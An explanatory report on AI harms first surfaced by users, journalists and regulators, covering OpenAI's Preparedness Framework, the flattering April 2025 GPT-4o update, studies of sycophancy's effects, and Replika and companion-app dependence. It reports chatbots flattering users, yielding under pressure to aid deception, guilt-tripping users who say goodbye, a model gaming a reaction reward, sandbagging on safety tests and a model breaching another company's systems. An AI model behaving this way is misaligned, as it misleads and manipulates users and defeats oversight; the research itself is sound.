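# AI harms first identified by users, journalists and courts rather than AI developers

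## How AI developers decide which harms to test for

Before releasing a chatbot, AI developers test it for harms that someone at the company has thought of and judged worth the effort. Developers learned of several serious harms of the mid-2020s from user complaints, reporters' investigations or families' lawsuits, and built tests for them afterwards. An outside report is an account of harm from someone who does not work for the developer, such as a user, journalist, plaintiff or judge. How a harm gets onto a developer's list of possible harms, and how little the developer may do once it is there, help explain why outside reports sometimes came first.

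Many of these harms, including sycophancy and emotional reliance, arise in ordinary conversation, without anyone trying to misuse the system. Sycophancy is the tendency of a model (the trained AI system behind a chatbot) to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other relationships or obligations, or to harm the user's wellbeing. It can develop with a general assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or with a companion chatbot, which is one designed or used for ongoing friendship, romance or emotional support.

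### From a category to a release decision

Developers usually start with a risk taxonomy, a categorized list of harms an AI system might cause. A category like "misinformation" is too vague to test, so once a developer has chosen it, someone writes a threat model, which describes in advance who or what could cause harm with the system and by what steps. In a threat model for misinformation, a propagandist might have the model write two hundred fake local news stories and post them from false accounts, and readers would believe them.

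Each step suggests something to measure. The developer could count how often the model agrees to write such stories, or check whether readers can tell them from real ones. Somebody then has to pick a pass mark, and somebody has to decide what happens when a model misses it. However good the test is, it is launch-blocking only if a miss stops the release rather than just changing a number on an internal chart.

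The choice of threat model also determines which harms go untested. A test of whether a model helps propagandists can't detect whether it misinforms a worried person who asks an honest question, although both harms count as "misinformation".

### Research taxonomies

Researchers have produced taxonomies with dozens or hundreds of entries. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published one of the most widely used in papers from 2021 and 2022. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes it as six groups divided into 21 subcategories. The groups are malicious use; misinformation; human autonomy and integrity; information and safety; representation and toxicity; and harms to society, the economy or the environment. Emotional reliance would fit best under human autonomy and integrity. The DeepMind researchers later distinguished three layers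 at which harm can originate: the system's technical capability, people's interaction with it, and its wider effect on society.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a taxonomy of risks collected from 43 existing frameworks. It contained 967 risks when Rao and colleagues wrote. It classifies each risk by cause (whether a human or an AI brings it about, on purpose or not, before or after the system goes into use) and by subject. The subject headings follow the DeepMind groups, with a seventh for failures and limitations of AI systems themselves.

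Unlike a taxonomy, which can include harms that have never happened, an incident database is a public collection of reported cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, where contributors submit reports and volunteer editors review them and group the media coverage of each incident. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, according to Rao and colleagues. It is therefore unlikely to include a harm that no reporter has covered.

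None of these collections obliges a company to do anything. A researcher can add a risk to a taxonomy without saying how to measure it or how much of it would be too much, and has no power to hold back a product.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Frontier safety frameworks are company policies that list far fewer harms. In them, a company commits to test its most advanced, or "frontier", models for a few extreme dangers and to withhold a model whose dangers it cannot control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), for example, sets out both its list and the reasoning behind it. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research on itself.

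OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can construct them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.
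4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before frontier AI (OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline).
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

These criteria suit sudden catastrophes. Emotional reliance grows over weeks or months in one person's life, so it doesn't fit the fifth criterion well. It probably doesn't fit the fourth either, since people formed damaging attachments long before chatbots. Whether it meets the severity criterion is less clear. A product with a very large number of users could gravely injure thousands of them one at a time, and OpenAI's definition leaves open whether injuries that add up this way count.

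OpenAI acknowledges that it set a high bar. It says the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This reasoning has some merit, since no company could run a launch-blocking test for each of 967 risks, and a policy that tried would probably have weak tests for most of them. But testing for harms outside the tracked categories then depends on what the company's other processes require.

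OpenAI also has a second tier of "research categories", below the tracked categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. These include nuclear and radiological weapons and a model's ability to deliberately underperform on safety tests. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and measurements for these capabilities, and may later move them to the tracked tier.

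The biological category illustrates the steps from threat model to release. At the first of its two thresholds, "High", the main worry is terrorism by people without state backing. A model crosses that threshold if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give. (The second threshold, "Critical", covers help with dangerous new agents, among other things, and requires safeguards even during development.) OpenAI cannot safely watch novices try to make such a weapon, so it relies on proxies.

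OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes one of these proxies. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures from their own work, planted realistic mistakes in them, and produced 156 questions about what had gone wrong. Twelve independent experts took the test. OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold", the score it treats as a sign that a model may have reached the danger point, and Astra exceeded it with 48.4%.

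A high score indicates a more dangerous capability, but it does not by itself stop a release. Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper study. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that has crossed the "High" threshold cannot be deployed until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the committee also examines evidence on how well the safeguards work. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

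OpenAI runs the capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but it gives little information about how the model tends to treat an ordinary user who wants nothing dangerous. The framework's scope also centers on capability. It covers new frontier models, and it covers updates to existing ones if the updates have a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold, so an update that changed only a chatbot's manner would normally fall outside it.

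Version 2 still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law, and wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had already begun. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still directed readers to the announcement of the April 2025 version, and OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version by early December 2026.

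### The removal of persuasion

The framework also covered persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, until version 2 dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigned the risk to the Model Spec (the company's published account of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI explained in the framework itself that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, given its definition of severe harm, and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It did not move persuasion to the research categories, where it put nuclear risks.

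Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, presented this as OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion and that other teams at OpenAI could handle the moderate risks. But the first version of the framework had also defined "High" and "Critical" levels of persuasion, and a model at "High" would be roughly as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country's mind. The commentary argues that society could not cope with a model at the "Critical" level, and that a preparedness policy is meant to track such risks well before they become problems.

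OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In the same revision, OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" levels because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work under the framework. The "medium" rating had therefore probably not held any model back. But the critics seem right that by ending its commitment to keep measuring persuasion, OpenAI gave up the chance of an early warning if a later model reached a higher level.

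Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began to roll out an update to ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within a week. A test based on OpenAI's discussion of persuasion could easily have missed the flattery, because that discussion is mostly about political manipulation and influence operations, in which someone uses a model to persuade other people.

### Four stages of identification

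The persuasion case shows that a company can recognise and even measure a harm without letting the result affect a release. The process can be divided into four stages: someone names the harm, someone measures it, the developer makes release depend on the result, and the developer acts on the harm, for instance by retraining a model, withdrawing it or adding a safeguard to the product.

A harm can be named and measured without affecting whether a model is released. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot sometimes tells tenants that they have longer to answer an eviction notice than the law allows. An academic includes "wrong legal deadlines" in a taxonomy of AI harms. Two years later, an engineer at the developer writes 300 sample notices, finds that the model gets the deadline wrong for 27 of them, and puts the 9% error rate on a chart that the team updates with every new model. Nobody sets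 a maximum acceptable rate. The next model gets 14% wrong, and the company releases it anyway because no rule makes release depend on the error rate.

Suppose a local newspaper then finds a dozen families who lost their homes after following the chatbot's advice. The developer can truthfully say that it knew about the problem before the newspaper did, because the academic had named it and the engineer had measured it, but the developer had done nothing about it. A claim that outsiders were "first" to identify a harm means little unless the reader knows whether they were first to name it, measure it or find people it had affected.

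The stages can also happen in a different order. A company can withdraw a model overnight because of complaints, before anyone has a test for what was wrong with it. Some stages are easier to check from outside than others. A dated paper proves that someone had named a harm, and a published score proves that someone had measured it. But usually only the company knows whether a bad score would have stopped a launch, unless it describes its rules or a court makes it hand over its records.

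In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of its process for approving releases, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By September 2026 it was publishing scores for emotional reliance among users under 18. Those scores appear in the model-safety chapter of the Astra system card, separately from the tracked categories. OpenAI compares them with its previous model's scores, whereas the laboratory test has a threshold based on expert performance. Outsiders can therefore see whether the new model improved on the last one, but not what score would have been bad enough to delay the release.

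## Users and the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

ChatGPT's default model in April 2025 was GPT-4o. OpenAI had added it to the chatbot in May 2024 and, by its own count, released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness within a year. The late April update is the clearest case of user complaints forcing a developer to act within days.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI otherwise did little to announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

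Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising them absurdly. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes one in which it appeared "proud" of a user for deciding to come off medication. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quoted its reply to a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000.

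Screenshots like these are poor evidence of how often a model flatters people, since users post the silliest replies and some were clearly trying to provoke them. But OpenAI was also watching early usage and its feedback data, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should.

That day Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic and annoying. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation. A company can do this quickly because it requires no retraining. But Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) that instructions alone cannot remove flattery once training has built it into a model.

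On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman said the rollback was complete for free users by Tuesday, with paying users to follow.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on Tuesday 29 April, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, on Friday 2 May, it named the training changes it suspected and described the review that the update had passed.

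### What OpenAI's review showed

The last of the review's four main parts was an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their ratings and behaviour.

| Part of the review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
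| Hands-on expert testing | Conversations between the model and staff who design its behaviour | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
| A/B test | A small number of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

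OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk "for a while" and had instructed the model in its Model Spec to avoid it. The company tested for some other misbehaviour, such as deception, but used those tests more to follow progress than to stop a launch.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

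The two accounts differ on how clearly the hands-on testers had seen the problem. OpenAI wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

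The difference affects how harshly to judge the release. A vague feeling that a model is "off" is hard to act on, and a company that held back every model that made a tester uneasy would release very little. A specific complaint about excessive validation would have been much easier to check, for example by giving both versions the same hundred bad business plans and comparing the responses. On either account, OpenAI's own staff had warned it before any user complained, and it released the update because of the positive A/B results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

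In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, hallucination (the model making things up) and reliability as possible grounds for blocking a launch. This would apply even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment and the A/B test results looked good. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, fuller release notes, and an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before release.

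### How user ratings can train a model to flatter

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Different signals represent correctness, helpfulness, safety or users' approval, and OpenAI decides how much weight to give each one.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had said in its first account that it already used these ratings to shape its models, so the update probably gave them a new role or more influence. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user may press thumbs-up because a reply is right or because it is pleasant, and the rating doesn't show which.

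An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how the ratings can take over. A user asks for an opinion on a weak short story. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main reward, which stands for accuracy and real helpfulness, and 0.5 on user ratings. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.8 on ratings. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined scores are:

- frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
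- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w* = 0.6 + 0.2*w*

Training favours the flattering reply when ratings carry more than 40% of the weight (*w* > 0.4), and the frank reply when they carry less. It can favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants it to.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together tipped the model into sycophancy. This can happen in the example too. Suppose ratings start with 20% of the weight and two teams each propose a change that adds 12 percentage points. With either change alone, ratings have 32% of the weight and the frank reply wins by 0.704 to 0.664, so each team would see a frank model if it tested its change separately. With both changes, ratings have 44% and the flattering reply wins by 0.688 to 0.668.

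In the real case, OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it suspected that changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its data had also contributed. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported the same main cause: OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

An A/B test that measures liking will then record the fault as a success. In the example, replacing the frank model with the flattering one raises the average user rating from 0.5 to 0.8, which looks like a large improvement. The test doesn't show the main reward falling from 0.8 to 0.6, because users have no way to report it. The test repeats the measurement that caused the problem, so it isn't an independent check. Counting how often people return doesn't help either if they return for the flattery.

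*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from spring 2025, describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers rewarded chatbots for replies that users were predicted to mark with a "love" symbol, then tested each version in a live product on at least a million prompts. A moderate weight on this reward raised love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The heavily weighted model, which would have been chosen on reaction rate alone, also began to end conversations unnecessarily, apparently because doing so earned reactions.

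Asking users directly about flattery might have helped, since a thumbs-up button doesn't record whether they noticed any. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic as far more sycophantic than restrained ones. The difference was 2.32 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and researchers usually call 0.8 large. People can evidently recognise heavy flattery when someone asks them about it.

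### What sycophancy does to people

Researchers had studied sycophantic models for years before the update, but most experiments on how such models affect users came afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy was, giving 11 models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of those cases.

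The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read either a reply that endorsed their conduct or one that agreed with the forum readers' verdict. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

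| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, sycophantic vs. non-sycophantic | Willingness to repair, sycophantic vs. non-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether participants believed a human wrote the reply | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

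The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, though still clear. Neither a warmer style nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to either judgment. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

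Cheng and colleagues compared a model that endorsed the user's conduct with one that disapproved of it. They had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the two conditions may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite, rather than from flattery making them less so.

A later set of studies did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side, and found smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions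 (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family (*d* = 0.19), but they did not spend less time with other people.

In another study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party to a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that it matters a great deal what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

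Other experiments looked at beliefs. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, while standard models apparently had no effect on attitudes. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Even an ordinary chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices working on problems corrected more of their false beliefs with a less sycophantic chatbot than with a more sycophantic one.

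*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general harm. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to divide money or what stock price to forecast. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI model or had no chat, and then chose. The model was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with people who had no chat, those who used the model moved 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

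The likely reason is that the model also gave people information they lacked. Accuracy on questions with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but choices did not become significantly more extreme than without a chat. That is reassuring about investment decisions, but it may not carry over to a quarrel with a partner, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story and has few facts to add.

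The experiments also gave conflicting results on whether people want flattery. Of 500 people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. Its participants rated a deliberately objective chatbot as less respectful than an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones, although they chatted with all four for about as long. People may dislike getting less flattery than they are used to without wanting much more. If so, making a sycophantic model franker will worsen its A/B test results, while adding flattery will only sometimes improve them, as it did in OpenAI's test of HH.

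None of these studies tested the April update, so its effect on users remains unknown. They also provide little evidence about people in a mental health crisis, including those with the delusions that journalists later reported.

### How sycophantic current models are

Two days after OpenAI's first account, Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that experts saw no easy fix for the problem. Measurements from 2026 support this view.

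*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in simulated conversations. A second AI model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to the replies, for example by insisting, pleading or citing personal experience. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review pressed the chatbot to help justify manipulating test data. A third model judged whether the chatbot gave way, praised too much or slanted the evidence. With ordinary instructions, the models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%.

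The researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and where they had two drafts of a scenario, they preferred one that a particular model had already failed. These figures therefore don't mean that Astra flatters people in a quarter of everyday conversations. But the results do suggest a weakness in shorter tests, because 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the chatbot's first reply.

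Telling the models to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy, to 3.1% for Astra and 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it also made their replies colder. On 110 separate scenarios testing whether a chatbot properly acknowledged the user's feelings, Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and Gemini's from 5.5% to 41.8%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of this trade-off. With them, Astra's sycophancy rate was 8.2% and its replies became no colder. However, Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere.

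Anthropic found a milder version of the same trade-off in its Claude models. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often gave "wet blanket" replies (discouraging, dismissive or moralising).

Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear trend over time when they sent standard questions to 54 models from eight companies.

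Social pressure also still has a large effect on models' advice. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored models from 0 to 7 on their advice about a dementia-care measure that risked deceiving patients. As the person asking applied more pressure, GPT-5's average score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. At the highest pressure, Mistral Large mostly helped carry out the plan without mentioning the deception or any alternative.

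### Did releasing and correcting work?

One reading of the April 2025 episode is that the system for catching faults worked. OpenAI released an update, users spotted a fault that the company's tests had missed, and the first fix came about three days after the rollout began. OpenAI argued that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. This argument has some merit, because a few dozen testers can't reproduce the variety of 500 million weekly users, and a company that waited for a perfect test of personality would never release an update.

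OpenAI could have learned that the model was too flattering without a full release, since some of its own staff had already objected to its manner. The promised alpha phase would let the company hear from outspoken users while exposing only volunteers to the model. An ordinary A/B test is less likely to reveal their complaints, because it averages ratings and a few furious users hardly change the average.

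The correction was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced" behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version was the late March update, which staff called GG. Altman had just called "the last couple of" updates sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users' complaints led OpenAI to reverse the sudden increase in flattery, but much of the earlier increase remained.

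This is probably a general weakness of relying on complaints. People noticed HH because it differed so much from the version they had used on Wednesday. If OpenAI had spread the same change over six updates, users would have had no sharp contrast to screenshot. Users also have little reason to complain when a chatbot has persuaded them that they are right, especially if they mistake its agreement for objectivity, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. In March, a month before the outcry, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and who wrote to describe wonderful conversations rather than to report a fault.

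Releasing the update and then correcting it therefore fixed the part of the problem that users found ridiculous. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

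## Users' dependence on companion chatbots

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, people protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users complained that ChatGPT had lost the warmth of GPT-4o, which users had criticized as excessive in April.

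A developer that relies on complaints may not learn how attached its satisfied users are until it changes or withdraws the product. The protests that follow are good evidence that users were attached, but weaker evidence that the attachment harmed them, because people also grieve for friends and pets that were good for them.

### Replika in 2023

The American company Luka runs Replika, an app in which users create a virtual friend, partner or mentor. Reuters reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) that the app had 2 million users in March 2023, including 250,000 who paid. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) notes that roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

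Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy, partly because of outside reports. The urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cites press accounts of tests on Replika, as well as app-store reviews in which users complained of inappropriate sexual content. The Garante also found that the app asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were under age.

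The Garante's order was mainly about children, but it also covered emotionally vulnerable people in general. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve users' mood, and the Garante reasoned that a product that affects mood could increase the risks to such people. The order did not mention dependence.

That same month, Replika's chatbots stopped engaging in erotic role-play worldwide. Users who tried to start a sexual conversation got a polite refusal. De Freitas and colleagues describe the change as a response to the Italian order. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order or with investors, and that she wanted to set safety standards.

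Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his chatbot Lily Rose in the app, called her "a shell of her former self". On Reddit, so many users said they were in crisis that moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. The share of posts on the Replika forum about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the update, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Given the timing, the update probably caused the rise, although such posts were still only about one in 150.

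De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their chatbot than to their best human friend and expected to mourn losing it more than any other technology they owned. The researchers recruited them from Reddit forums devoted to Replika, where the most attached users probably gather, and did not claim they were typical.

On 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the old version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". A day later, a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Kuyda in *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. More may have switched later, but the figure suggests that the devastated users were a small minority.

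In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €5 million fine for Luka, the developer of Replika, which appealed. The authority found that in February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for its use of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify users' ages. These are breaches of data protection law, so the fine did not settle whether attachment to Replika had harmed anyone.

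### How dependence can form

Suppose someone moves to a small town after a divorce and installs a companion app for the evenings. The app answers immediately at any hour, while friends may be asleep or busy. On a bad night the app is the easier choice, and the user gets into the habit of turning to it first.

The app also remembers what users tell it. For example, if a user mentions a sister's operation, the chatbot can ask the next day how it went. Each disclosure makes later conversations more personal and a replacement less attractive, since the user would have to tell a new chatbot or friend everything again. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a 12-week study of 25 Replika users in which relationships generally developed gradually in this way.

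A chatbot with a name and a consistent character seems like a particular individual, and users can then come to feel responsible for it. A study of 582 posts by Replika users, summarised in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, found that users felt their chatbot had needs and emotions they had to attend to. The researchers compared this to emotional dependence in dysfunctional human relationships.

Validation makes a chatbot easier company than other people. Replika users in one set of interviews valued it for being accepting and non-judgmental, which matters to people who feel judged elsewhere, and with good reason. But friends sometimes disagree or want to talk about their own problems, and this can start to feel like hard work by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found a small effect of this sort in a three-week experiment with a sycophantic chatbot.

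Finally, the user says goodnight and the chatbot asks them not to go. If the user stays, and on other evenings skips a phone call or turns down an invitation so they can spend time with the chatbot, they will have fewer people to call the next time they feel lonely, and their attachment to the chatbot will start to reinforce itself. Many users never get this far. The evidence for the earlier steps comes largely from interviews and forum posts, which can show that the steps occur but not how often one leads to the next.

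### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Researchers have tested the last step most directly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or describing physically holding them back.

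| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) |
| Replika | 62 (31%) |
| Character.ai | 53 (26.5%) |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) |
| Flourish | 0 |

The paper's headline rate of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to about 31%. Flourish's result shows that an app can offer companionship without these replies. The results do not show whether the other companies wanted their chatbots to respond this way. PolyBuzz and Character.ai advertise millions of characters, many of them created by users, and a character may be clingy because it was described that way. But all five companies earn more when people stay longer, so they had little commercial reason to prevent these replies.

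De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
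| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Complaint that the user had not answered | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user by the arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

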